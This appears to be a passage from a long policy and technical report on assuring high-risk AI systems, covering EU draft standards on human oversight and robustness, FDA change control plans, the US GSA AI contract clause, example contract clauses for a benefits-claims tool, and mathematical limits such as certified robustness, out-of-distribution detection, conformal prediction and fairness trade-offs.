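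Redesigning the tool to handle phone photographs could bring all the high-risk requirements into force at once, which gives the supplier a reason to leave the fault in place. The supplier and the authority might well disagree about whether a particular retraining counted as a significant design change.

### The European drafts

A harmonised standard turns a legal requirement into technical specifications. The European Commission requests the standard, the European standards organisations write it, and the Commission then reviews it. If the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, a system that complies with the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements, and an authority that disagrees has to prove that it does not. Providers may demonstrate compliance in another way, but the Commission calls the standards "decisive for legal certainty".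 The Commission had asked the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to finish the standards by August 2025, but they missed that deadline.

The most relevant series is prEN 18229 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), it had two parts in February 2026, one on logging, transparency and human oversight and the other on accuracy and robustness. It now has five. CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is the draft on logging, and Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists transparency as the second part. DIN, the German standards institute, published the third part as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and lists accuracy and robustness as separate projects.

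| Part | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logging | Draft sent to national members for comment in May 2026 |
| 2 | Transparency | In development |
| 3 | Human oversight | Draft published on 7 August 2026, open for comment in Germany until 7 October |
| 4 | Accuracy | Project begun on 4 August 2026 |
| 5 | Robustness | Project begun on 4 August 2026 |

The joint draft on accuracy and robustness was ready to go to the Commission in February. The new projects may reuse much of it, but the split leaves work on robustness well behind work on human oversight.

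CEN and CENELEC (2025) have shortened their procedure for approving standards. If the national members approve a draft at the enquiry stage, CEN and CENELEC can skip the final vote and leave the comments for the next edition. A first edition could therefore contain faults that commenters had already pointed out. National members can still reject a draft at the enquiry stage. The draft on quality management attracted 1,288 comments and failed to win enough support in January 2026, ETUC reported. It has since been published as EN 18286.

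### Human oversight in prEN 18229-3

The draft on human oversight divides intervention into four functions, each with its own clause in DIN's table of contents: disregard, override, reverse and transition to a safe state. In the benefits office, they might work like this:

- Disregard: the caseworker sets the tool's ruling aside and assesses the claim from the beginning.
- Override: the caseworker enters a different decision, which replaces the ruling.
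- Reverse: the caseworker undoes a ruling that has already taken effect, so a stopped payment starts again.
- Safe state: the tool stops deciding claims, and all new ones go to staff.

Each function needs its own test. An assessor could check an override on the caseworker's screen but would have to follow a reversal into the payment system. The safe state also needs to be chosen carefully, because tenants would suffer if the tool simply switched off and left their claims waiting.

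Another clause covers the reaction timeframe, because an override that works can still come too late. Suppose payments change 24 hours after a ruling, but a caseworker takes three days to reach the file. The office would need to delay the change longer or get to files sooner. Other clauses deal with overloaded staff and with cases where real-time intervention is technically impossible. The draft also distinguishes between retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring.

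The clause on testing for automation bias could do more than Article 14, which requires only that people be enabled to remain aware of it. To run such a test, an office could give the same 200 claims to two similar groups of caseworkers and show only one group the tool's rulings, 20 of them deliberately wrong. If the group without the rulings decides 18 of those 20 claims correctly and the other group only 12, seeing the rulings probably caused six more errors. The test would understate the bias if staff knew they were being watched and read the files more carefully than usual.

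### Spanish advice on robustness

While the robustness standard is unfinished, providers can use a non-binding guideline from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025). The guideline cites prEN 18229-2 for accuracy and robustness, but the standard with that number now covers transparency.

AESIA recommends six steps. The provider sets robustness objectives and metrics, plans experiments, runs them, analyses the results against the metrics, interprets them, and decides whether the system is robust enough. If it isn't, the provider goes back to whichever step needs work and repeats the process until the system is.

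The objectives can cover stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability. Stability and sensitivity both concern how much an output may change when the input changes. AESIA's example for sensitivity is an insulin pump, whose doses must stay within the manufacturer's recommended limits. Relevance concerns which inputs drive the output, so that an assessor can check whether the system bases its correct outputs on appropriate inputs. For agents, reachability concerns whether the system's decisions lead it to its goals or into failure states.

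One worked example involves a system that classifies written reports as true or false. Classifying a true report as false is the more serious error, because nobody then handles the report properly. The provider selects equal numbers of true and false reports, randomly changes 5% of the words in each using a general Spanish word list, and compares the system's results on the originals and the altered copies.

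The example gives no limit on how many classifications may change before the system fails. Random substitutions can also change a report's meaning, for instance by removing a "not", and a different classification may then be correct. A provider would need people to check a sample of the altered reports before counting every changed classification as an error.

This tests local robustness, which is robustness to small changes around particular examples. AESIA warns that the result does not extend to other examples, and recommends also checking global robustness, which covers every input in a specified range. Guaranteeing global robustness usually requires formal verification, a mathematical proof about the system's behaviour.

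The six steps allow a provider to respond to a failure by improving the system or by changing the metrics, the experiments or the way it collects data. Changing the test can be legitimate, since the first one may have been bad, but a provider that keeps revising it until the system passes has shown very little. An auditor should ask for every version of the test, with the results.

For systems in use, AESIA advises providers to give deployers dashboards that track the robustness metrics. The system should alert the people responsible when robustness deteriorates, and shut down automatically if nobody responds within a time set as safe. If the provider can no longer maintain the robustness figures in its documentation, it should correct the documentation and notify the deployers. The benefits office would then learn from its supplier, rather than from tenants who had lost their payments, that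 performance on photographs had dropped.

### Robustness, adaptability and intervention in ISO/IEC 25059

The international standard ISO/IEC 25059 defines terms for describing the quality of AI systems. The draft of its second edition, CEN's *Software engineering* (2025), lists robustness, learning and human intervention separately, so specification writers can require each by name.

The draft treats robustness as part of reliability and defines it as the degree to which a system can "maintain its level of functional correctness under any circumstances". Functional correctness means giving correct results with the precision needed. As a pass/fail test, this definition would be impossible to meet, and the draft notes that AI systems do not usually give correct results in all observed circumstances. A buyer who uses the definition still has to specify the circumstances and how much loss of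 correctness is acceptable.

Functional adaptability, a part of functional suitability, is the degree to which a system can accurately acquire information from data, or from the results of its earlier actions, and use it in future predictions. A system can have this property without continuous learning, for example by switching between models when its environment changes. According to the draft, more adaptability is not always better, because some systems' earlier choices can make them more likely to produce unhelpful results.

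User controllability, a part of interaction capability, is the degree to which a user can appropriately intervene in time. Intervenability, a part of security, is the degree to which an operator can intervene in time to prevent harm or a hazard.

In the draft's terms, the caseworker's ability to reverse the student loan ruling is user controllability, and getting the next student's claim right is functional adaptability. A tool whose model never changes could score well on controllability and robustness but have no adaptability. The draft has no separate term for resisting a mistaken correction, and none for calibration.

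### Changes approved in advance

The maker of an authorised medical device normally has to return to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For software that its maker wants to retrain, this could mean a new submission for each version. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The maker can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission, provided it follows the agreed method.

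Under the FDA's final guidance, first issued in December 2024, a plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists the intended changes, which should be few, specific and testable. It also states whether the maker will apply them automatically or manually, and to all devices or only at certain sites. The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the software, evaluate it against acceptance criteria and release the update. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

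Suppose a program flags collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, and the FDA has authorised it for two makes of X-ray machine. The plan allows the program's manufacturer to retrain it on new images and to add a third make. For each new version, the protocol requires a test on images from hospitals that supplied no training data, with radiologists determining the right answers. For each make separately, the program must find at least 92% of collapsed lungs and raise a false alarm on at most 8% of the other images. These figures are invented. If a version finds 95% on the two old makes and 89% on the third, the manufacturer cannot add the third make, even if the version's average across all three is above 92%.

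The plan has to keep the device within its intended use, so the maker would need a new submission to have the program detect pneumonia as well or give results directly to patients.

Corrections here are made through new versions of the product. When a radiologist rejects a false alarm, the image may join the next set of training data, but the program changes only if the whole new version passes the protocol's tests. The delay is a drawback, but it gives the maker a chance to catch a radiologist's mistake before the program is trained on it. Passing doesn't prove that the original error is gone unless the protocol includes new cases of the same kind.

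The AI Act has a similar provision. Under Article 43, if a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first conformity assessment do not count as substantial modifications. However, the Omnibus notes that among the uses in Annex III, outside assessors currently have a role only for biometric systems. The supplier of the benefits tool would therefore write and assess its own plan, whereas the X-ray company has to persuade the FDA.

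### General requirements or fixed thresholds

The argument for general requirements is that the AI Act covers systems as different as those used for exam marking, credit scoring and border control. In *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) writes that standards may not be able to set accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. A minimum accuracy of 95% would let a benefits tool get 2,000 out of 40,000 claims wrong each year, but it could exclude a medical screening program that misses fewer cases than any alternative.

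The JRC argues that a document containing only recommendations cannot support a presumption of conformity, and that requirements must be clear enough to verify. It says standards should set criteria for choosing metrics and thresholds, and require the provider to show that its choices are appropriate and effective. For human oversight, standards should define how to test, with real people where necessary, whether the measures reduce risk.

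Fixed legal thresholds are easier to enforce than ones suppliers choose themselves. One supplier of benefits tools might set its minimum accuracy at 97% and another at 90%, each with a well-documented justification. An authority that considers 90% too low has to argue about the meaning of "appropriate", and it also carries the burden of proof if the second supplier has followed a harmonised standard. With a legal minimum of 95%, the authority would only have to run the test. Suppliers who choose their own thresholds also have an incentive to choose ones they already meet.

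Without a legal minimum, an authority has no figure to enforce. If the law sets one, suppliers may tune their products to the official test and stop improving once they pass, and a figure that was demanding when legislators chose it may soon be too easy. These problems are reasons to revise the figure and keep the test data secret, rather than to omit it.

The FDA's procedure avoids much of the conflict. Its general rules determine what a plan must contain, while each device has its own acceptance criteria. The maker proposes the figures, the agency can reject them, and they bind the maker once approved. Expert staff must review each product, which would be expensive for all the systems covered by Annex III.

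Setting thresholds for narrow groups of similar systems would be cheaper. The JRC expects requirements for particular sectors or types of system to supplement the general ones where necessary. For example, a standard for benefits tools could limit how much less accurate a tool may be on photographs than on scans, and set a maximum time for reversing a wrongly stopped payment. Without such a standard, the supplier will choose the figures unless the office negotiates its own in the contract.

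## What buyers write into contracts

A contract can set the figures that the law leaves to the supplier, but the US government's new standard clause for AI sets very few. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for use across the federal government, announced the final text on 28 September 2026. The clause took effect on 19 October, according to the law blog Inside Government Contracts. It is a "class deviation", which lets GSA apply it before formal rulemaking. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the clause covers products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. It would probably apply if a federal agency bought a benefits tool that used a language model to read payslips.

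### Terms of the GSA clause

*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes the terms on accuracy, testing and suspension. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) describes the terms on replacement models and records.

| Property | Term | How firm the duty is |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory | Arguably only "reasonable efforts" |
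| Robustness | Report material changes that degrade performance or truthfulness, or weaken safeguards | Seven calendar days after identifying the change |
| Robustness | Offer a replacement model alongside the old one, for 30 days (major versions) or 15 (minor) | Reasonable efforts |
| Any of the three | Let the government run its own automated assessments | A right for the government; best efforts from the supplier to provide the tools |
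| Response to correction | Let the government suspend use at any time | An unconditional right |
| Response to correction | Provide a summary of the system's recorded actions | Only as far as the system records them |

None of these terms sets an accuracy rate, a calibration error or a share of corrections that must succeed.

The requirement closest to calibration is that the contractor "must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The same sentence begins by requiring "reasonable efforts" to design and configure the model for accuracy, and lawyers could argue about whether that qualifier also applies to acknowledging uncertainty. Either way, a chatbot that ended every answer with a warning would seem to comply, but the warnings would not help users decide which answers to check. To find out whether warnings were informative, an agency would have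 to compare error rates in answers with and without them.

The seven-day notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the supplier evaluated it and any negative effects found. As Zava points out, the seven days start when the supplier identifies the problem, so the notice may come after the damage. If an update on 1 March makes the benefits tool worse at reading payslips and the supplier notices on 20 March, the notice is due by 27 March. By then, an office that handles 40,000 claims a year would have put more than 2,800 of them through the worse version. A supplier that doesn't measure performance after an update may never identify the problem.

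The duty also seems to apply only when the supplier changes the product. When claimants switch from scans to photographs, the supplier could argue that it owes no notice even if accuracy falls sharply.

The contractor's duties when a model is replaced depend largely on who controls the old one. If a third party retires it, the contractor must pass on that company's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor once it is available. In a current example from Zava, Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire one of its Claude Sonnet models on 30 November. A contractor that used all five business days would have told its customer on 7 October, leaving 54 days to test a successor and switch.

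The right to run assessments is the strongest of these terms for a buyer that wants measured results. The government can test the system as the supplier has configured it for its users, on bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factor it chooses, so it could measure calibration or accuracy on photographs. According to Wiley's alert, the clause also overrides conflicting terms of service, so a supplier couldn't use its standard terms to forbid such a test. But without a threshold, the parties may disagree about whether a result of 91% is a failure. The government can suspend the product anyway, though a small benefits office would find that harder because it would have to process every claim by hand.

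Suspension covers only the simplest response to correction, which is stopping. No term in the table requires the system to revise an answer, keep a correction or resist a mistaken one. The record of actions could help an agency investigate these abilities, since it covers intermediate steps, the choice of model, the sources retrieved and access by human reviewers. This record is a summary and, according to the clause, "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". If the product can't produce the record when the contract begins, the supplier can offer an interim substitute while making best efforts to build the function.

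### The dispute over the drafts

GSA published a first draft in March 2026 and a second in June, and received more than 75 comments on the second. The June draft relied on "unbiased AI principles" and prohibited suppliers from building partisan or ideological judgements into a model. The final text replaces most of this with a requirement to make reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity. The duty to acknowledge uncertainty predates the final text, since Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) quotes similar language from the June draft.

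Some of the other changes favor the government, and others favor suppliers. The June version let the government suspend a model until the supplier had satisfactorily addressed its performance problems. The final clause lets it suspend use at any time, with no stated condition for resuming. The clause no longer covers AI that suppliers use only internally, and its duties pass only to subcontractors that handle government data. GSA also capped a supplier's liability for the cost of removing a system after termination for cause at 25% of the affected order's value, or $100,000 on a $400,000 order.

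Many suppliers objected that they could not control models made by other companies. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, which sells a platform that runs such models, called it irrational to hold a platform provider responsible for every aspect of a third party's system. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) similarly argued that companies that assemble products from other firms' models cannot guarantee a model's neutrality or compel its developer to disclose intermediate steps. The software trade body BSA wanted GSA to exempt most service providers for this reason.

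The objection is convincing where a contract regulates how someone else trained a model, but weaker where it sets a result for the finished product. A company that builds a benefits tool on another firm's model cannot inspect the training data, but it can test the tool on photographs before selling it, add a check on the model's answers, or choose a different model. The company still faces a real risk that the developer will change the model during the contract. The parties can share that risk through the price and the time allowed for repairs, which is easier when they know the score the tool must reach.

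Others also criticized vague wording. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, welcomed the removal of most references to unbiased AI principles with a "Hallelujah" (Will 2026, *'Hallelujah'*). She considered the requirement technically and contractually unworkable. The final clause still lets the government test for "unsolicited ideological content", and Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said that its meaning was unclear. An official could use such a term to reject a supplier for political reasons, which is harder to do when the buyer specifies the test before signing.

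Buyers and suppliers also disagree about how much of the test to reveal. Under the June draft, the government could test without warning and did not have to disclose its benchmarks in advance, according to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), a trade body, asked GSA to disclose the benchmarks at the time of contracting and give suppliers time to fix problems. Both positions have merit, because a supplier that knows the exact questions can train for them, while one that knows nothing about the test cannot price the contract or tell whether the buyer has changed the standard. A contract can disclose the measure, the kind of cases and the threshold but keep the cases themselves secret.

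### Effort or results

A duty to make reasonable efforts suits qualities that nobody can yet test well, and it protects a careful supplier from liability for every odd answer. It is harder to enforce than a threshold, because after a failure the buyer has to show that the supplier's efforts were unreasonable, and the supplier holds most of the evidence.

Buyers also need to check which parts of a document are binding. Australia's technical standard for government AI, for instance, separates required criteria from recommended ones. A contract that only requires the supplier to follow such a standard may leave the recommended criteria optional, so a buyer that needs one of them should make it an explicit requirement in the contract.

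"Calibration" also needs a definition, because engineers use the word for adjusting a system's settings when they install it. A supplier could adjust the benefits tool's settings and record that it had calibrated the tool without ever comparing confidence scores with outcomes.

### A clause on robustness

The three clauses below are examples with invented figures. They are written for a case where the benefits office receives 10,000 claims a quarter and the tool sends a claim to staff when its confidence is below 90%.

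> *Illustration of robustness.* The buyer will submit 2,000 past claims to the version of the tool in use, once with scanned documents and once with indoor phone photographs of the same documents. Two caseworkers will decide each claim beforehand, and a third will settle disagreements. The tool must match their decisions on at least 94% of the photographed claims, and must score no more than 2 percentage points lower on these than on the scans. The buyer will repeat the test every year and after any change to the tool or to a model it relies on. If a new kind of document, such as a screenshot, exceeds 5% of incoming claims, the buyer will add it to the test. If the tool fails, staff will handle all claims with the affected kind of document at the supplier's expense until the tool passes. After 60 days without a pass, the buyer may end the contract without charge.

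The screenshot rule covers the gap in the GSA clause, because a change in what claimants send is enough to trigger a retest.

A supplier could tune the tool to this test by training it on the 2,000 claims. Keeping the file secret won't prevent this if the tool runs on the supplier's servers, because the test sends every document there. The contract should therefore forbid the supplier to keep or train on test claims, and the buyer should replace some of them each time. If the supplier instead improves the tool on indoor photographs in general, the office gets what it wanted. The tool may still fail in conditions outside the test, such as creased paper under a flash, so the buyer can add a few of these without announcing them.

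Time is a more serious problem for a small office. At ten minutes a claim, two caseworkers who each decide the same 2,000 claims would need a total of 667 hours. The office can reuse most of the answers in later tests, but few small offices could spare that much time even once.

A test of 200 claims would take 67 hours but be much less reliable than one of 2,000. A tool whose true accuracy on photographs is 93.5%, just below the 94% threshold, would pass by luck about one time in five on 2,000 claims and more than two times in five on 200. Ten offices could each prepare 200 claims and run the larger test together. But the pooled score would describe the average office, so an office with unusual claimants should also check the results on its own 200.

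### A clause on calibration

> *This example clause tests calibration.* Each quarter the buyer will draw at random 600 rulings made with at least 90% confidence, and another 300 such rulings on self-employed claimants. Caseworkers who cannot see the tool's ruling or confidence will decide these claims afresh. In the first sample, the tool's average confidence must be within 3 percentage points of the share of its rulings that match the caseworkers' decisions. In the second, it must be within 5 points. At least half of all the tool's wrong rulings in the quarter must have had confidence below 90%. The buyer will repeat the test within a month of any update. If the tool fails, the buyer may raise the 90% cut-off and charge the supplier for the extra staff time. The supplier must correct the scores within 30 days or refund the quarter's fee.

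The requirement about wrong rulings prevents a supplier from passing with useless scores. Suppose the tool gives a confidence of 90% or more on 8,000 of the quarter's 10,000 claims, and the caseworkers find 24 wrong rulings in the sample of 600. That is 4%, which implies about 320 wrong rulings among the 8,000. Staff decide the other 2,000 claims anyway and find that the tool was wrong on 500. The tool therefore gave low confidence to 500 of about 820 wrong rulings, or 61%, so it passes.

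A tool that made the same 820 mistakes but gave every ruling 91.8% confidence would fail, because none of its mistakes would reach staff.

Tuning is difficult here because the supplier has not seen the correct answers for the new claims in the sample. The second sample checks the scores of self-employed claimants separately, but a supplier that knows the group in advance could correct the scores for that group alone. The contract could let the buyer choose a different group each quarter and name it only after the rulings are in.

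A small office may not have enough claims for a reliable quarterly test. If it reviews 150 confident rulings in a quarter and their true accuracy is 95%, chance alone can easily move the measured accuracy by 3.5 points either way, more than the clause's limit. Combining four quarters would reduce this to about 1.7 points, but scores that went wrong in January might then go unnoticed until the end of the year. Such an office could sensibly compromise by checking the figures every quarter and applying the financial penalty only to the annual result.

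### A clause on response to correction

> This illustrative clause covers a claims tool's response to correction. The buyer must be able to stop the tool from deciding claims within 10 minutes, without the supplier's help. In each of 50 trial reversals on invented claimants, the payment system must show the caseworker's decision within 24 hours. The buyer will also enter ten corrections taken from recent overrides. A week later, it will submit six new claims for each correction, three to which the correction applies and three similar ones to which it does not. The tool must handle at least 27 of the 30 claims in each group correctly. The buyer will then enter five corrections that contradict its written rules. The tool must not apply any of these to later claims unless a second member of staff has approved it. The buyer will repeat the tests every quarter and after any update. If the stop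 or a reversal fails, the buyer may suspend use and payment at once. If the tool fails any other test, the supplier must pay staff to check all decisions affected by stored corrections until the tool passes.

The clause's first sentence gives the office a practical version of GSA's right to suspend. A legal right to stop using a tool has limited value if only the supplier's engineers, in another time zone, can switch it off. The clause does not cover revising an answer during a conversation, which matters more for a chatbot than for a tool that sorts claims.

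The test uses ten corrections so that it covers ten rules. Thirty claims about student loans would show only whether the tool had learned the student loan rule. The reversal test also has a statistical limit, because even 50 successes out of 50 are compatible with a true failure rate of almost 6%.

A supplier might pass the test by having an employee write the ten corrections into the tool by hand. The buyer has no reason to complain if the employee does this for every correction all year, but if it happens only in the week of the test, the result doesn't show how corrections are handled the rest of the time. The buyer should therefore enter the test corrections through ordinary staff accounts, among the real ones, without telling the supplier.

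Small buyers can manage most of this test. Two caseworkers would each need about ten hours to process its 60 claims, but the office also needs a way to create invented claimants without sending anyone money.

### Who can run the tests

Smaller buyers could leave much of the work to a central purchaser. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, GSA intended its draft clause for government-wide contracts, which many agencies use to buy the same products. Under such contracts, a central body could test a tool once on photographs and share the result, which would spread the cost and make the test cases easier to keep secret. It would also have more power than a small office to refuse a product that failed.

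Suppliers will charge for the risk of refunds and repairs, and small suppliers may find that risk hardest to bear. PSC (2026), which represents government contractors, asked GSA for phased implementation and warned of disproportionate compliance burdens. A buyer could apply the thresholds without penalties in the first quarter, while both sides are still finding mistakes in the test.

Central testing works less well for correction. A tool may store and apply corrections the same way everywhere, but each office connects it to its own payment system, so each office has to check that a reversal restores a tenant's money.

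## What mathematics can guarantee

A mathematical proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried, such as every possible small change to an image, whereas a contract test covers only the claims that the buyer submits. But a proof depends on assumptions, and the buyer has to check whether they hold in the office that will use the system.

### Robustness to small changes

Formal verification can prove that changing a particular input by up to a given amount would not alter a neural network's output. Exact methods determine whether any such change would alter the output. Conservative methods either prove that none would or give no verdict, sometimes even when the output is safe. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reports that exact methods had not scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations (the intermediate values a network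 computes), which ruled out large image classifiers.

An alternative, randomised smoothing, doesn't require anyone to analyse the network. The system classifies many copies of an image, each with random noise added, and returns the most common class. A small change to the original image barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a large majority.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ the probability of the most common class, and p₂ the probability of the runner-up. The answer stays the same for every change to the image that is smaller than the certified radius

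R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1. With two classes and σ = 0.5, a class that wins 90% of the time has a radius of 0.64, and one that wins 99% of the time has a radius of 1.16.

The theorem holds for any network, but in practice the system has to estimate the probabilities by sampling. For photographs from ImageNet, a standard benchmark, Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image, which took 110 seconds, and accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. The table gives their results with the best noise level for each radius.

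| Radius | Correct and certified | Correct on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

A radius of 1.0 covers a complete change to one pixel value, or a change of 8 steps out of 255 to each of 1,000 values. This is useful against an attacker who makes changes too small for people to notice, but much less useful for images taken in a badly lit kitchen, because lighting affects the whole image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, so brightening all of them by one step is a change of about 1.5. Brightening them by 20 steps is a change of about 30, ten times the largest radius in the table.

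Cohen and colleagues also prove that the radius cannot be enlarged without further knowledge of the network, because for any larger change to the input, some classifier with the same probabilities would give a different answer. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes variants that certify regions of other shapes, but these too surround a particular input.

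A certificate guarantees that an answer is stable, but not that it is correct, which is a problem for novel inputs. If a claimant uploaded a holiday photograph by mistake, the benefits tool might classify it as proof of income and certify that answer with a large radius. A criterion based on smoothing should therefore state the radius, the share of a labelled test set that must be both correct and certified, and the permitted chance of a false certificate. Holiday photographs and creased payslips still need separate tests.

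### Limits on detecting unfamiliar inputs

A tool could handle the holiday photograph safely if it detected that the photograph was unlike anything in its training data. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that no method can learn to do this if any combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs is possible. They call detection learnable if a method that trains only on familiar inputs approaches the lowest achievable error as its training data grow. The method must do so for every combination under consideration, whatever the proportions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

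One reason is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs can look alike. Suppose that 10% of ordinary claims and all claims from fishermen show irregular monthly payments, and that the training data include no fishermen. If fishermen submit 1% of claims, flagging irregular payments produces 9.9 false alarms for each fisherman's claim it identifies. If they submit 20%, it produces 0.4. The better policy depends on the share of claims that come from fishermen, but the training data are the same in both cases.

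*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, because any finite set of examples is consistent with infinitely many boundaries between them.

Detection becomes learnable if unfamiliar cases are always at least a known distance from ordinary ones. Suppose, unrealistically, that every unfamiliar claim differed from every ordinary one by more than £200 in monthly income. A detector could then accept any claim within £200 of a training example and flag the rest. It would never miss an unfamiliar claim, and its false alarms would become rarer with more training examples. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well on benchmarks because the benchmark data have convenient properties of this sort. Fang and colleagues likewise find that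 detection is learnable for images that differ clearly in content and style, but they advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

Many detectors reduce each input to a single score, which can hide differences between inputs. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) extends a proof that, under mild conditions, quite different sets of inputs can produce identical distributions of scores. For example, a detector that scored documents by average brightness could not distinguish grey scans from high-contrast photographs with the same average.

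Monitoring after deployment has a similar limit. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) constructs two situations that produce identical scores. In the first, ordinary inputs have drifted harmlessly and more of them now look unusual. In the second, foreign inputs have arrived whose scores match those of the most unusual ordinary inputs. If foreign inputs make up a fifth of the total in the second situation, a detector that keeps false alarms at 5% in the first can catch only about 21% of them. This is a worst case, but no amount of unlabelled data would reveal whether an office was in it, so somebody has to examine a sample of the files.

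No supplier could therefore prove that it meets a requirement to detect "all unfamiliar inputs". A buyer can still require a minimum detection rate for each kind of input it can name, such as handwritten payslips, and review a random sample of unflagged claims to find other kinds.

### Coverage that holds on average

Conformal prediction turns the scores of almost any model into sets of possible answers that contain the correct answer at a guaranteed rate. It needs past cases with known answers, which the model has not trained on.

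Suppose the benefits office has 99 such claims. For each, it calculates a score of 1 minus the probability that the tool gave to the right answer, so a high score means a bad mistake. The 90th lowest score is 0.7. For each new claim, the tool lists every answer to which it gives a probability of at least 30%. A claim with probabilities of 80% for "eligible" and 20% for "not eligible" gets one answer. A claim with 60% and 40% gets both, and goes to a caseworker.

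The right answer will be on the list at least 90% of the time. The new claim's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking with the other 99, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states the general guarantee that the list contains the right answer with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the user's chosen error rate.

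This reasoning requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability distribution. Independent draws from one stable population meet this condition. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) warns that the term "distribution-free", often used to describe the method, should not be confused with robustness to distribution shift, which breaks exchangeability. Scans followed by phone photographs are not exchangeable, so the office would lose its guarantee in the spring when it began to accept photographs, even though the software would continue to report 90%.

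*Fuzzy Prediction Sets* (2025) points out that the guarantee is also an average over possible sets of calibration claims. An office has only one set, so its actual coverage could easily be anywhere from about 84% to 95% with 99 claims, or from about 88% to 92% with 999.

Coverage can differ even more between groups. If the tool covers the right answer for 95% of employees, who make up four fifths of claimants, and for 70% of the self-employed, who make up the rest, its overall coverage is

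0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%.

Of 10,000 claims, the tool would miss the right answer on 400 from employees and 600 from the self-employed. The 90% guarantee would hold exactly across all claims, but most of the failures would fall on the self-employed, who make up a fifth of the claimants. Given enough past claims from each group, the office could calibrate the groups separately and get a 90% guarantee for both.

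Buyers could also misread the figure as the accuracy of the tool's decisions. Suppose the tool lists both answers for 3,000 of the 10,000 claims. Those lists always include the right answer, so all 1,000 failures are among the 7,000 claims that the tool would decide alone, and it gets about 14% of those wrong. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) uses conformal methods to give error guarantees for classifiers that can decline to answer, which is closer to what this office needs.

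A tool that always listed both answers would have perfect coverage and save no work. A criterion should therefore set a minimum share of claims for which the tool gives a single answer, and a maximum error rate on those claims. It should also require recalibration when the incoming documents change.

### Equal calibration and equal errors

Calibrating each group separately does not make the tool's mistakes equally common in each group. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove that the two aims generally conflict. Their result concerns a score for the probability that a person belongs to some class, such as people eligible for a benefit, and it covers three requirements:

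- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group with a score of 80%, 80% are eligible.
- Balance for the positive class: eligible people have the same average score in each group.
- Balance for the negative class: ineligible people have the same average score in each group.

The two balance requirements generalise equal error rates. All three requirements can be met at once only if the score predicts perfectly or the groups have the same share of eligible people.

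The proof takes a few lines of algebra. Let b be the share of a group that is eligible, y the average score of its eligible members, and x the average score of its ineligible members. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to b, so

b = yb + x(1 − b), and therefore x = (1 − y) × b/(1 − b).

If two groups have the same x and y but different b, the equation holds for both only when y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction.

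Suppose the benefits tool scores every claimant at either 80% or 20% and approves those with 80%. It assesses 100 employees and 100 self-employed people, and its scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups.

| | Employees | Self-employed |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 80% | 70, of whom 56 are eligible | 30, of whom 24 are eligible |
| Score of 20% | 30, of whom 6 are eligible | 70, of whom 14 are eligible |
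| Eligible people refused | 6 of 62 (10%) | 14 of 38 (37%) |
| Ineligible people approved | 14 of 38 (37%) | 6 of 62 (10%) |

An eligible self-employed person is almost four times as likely to be refused as an eligible employee. A similar disagreement arose over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. Critics objected that it overestimated the risk posed by Black defendants more often than that posed by white defendants, while its defenders replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. Kleinberg and colleagues show that both observations can be true.

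Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a score can come close to meeting all three requirements only if it is nearly perfect or the groups' shares are nearly equal. A contract that demands tight calibration in every group and nearly equal rates of wrongful refusal may therefore be impossible to fulfil.

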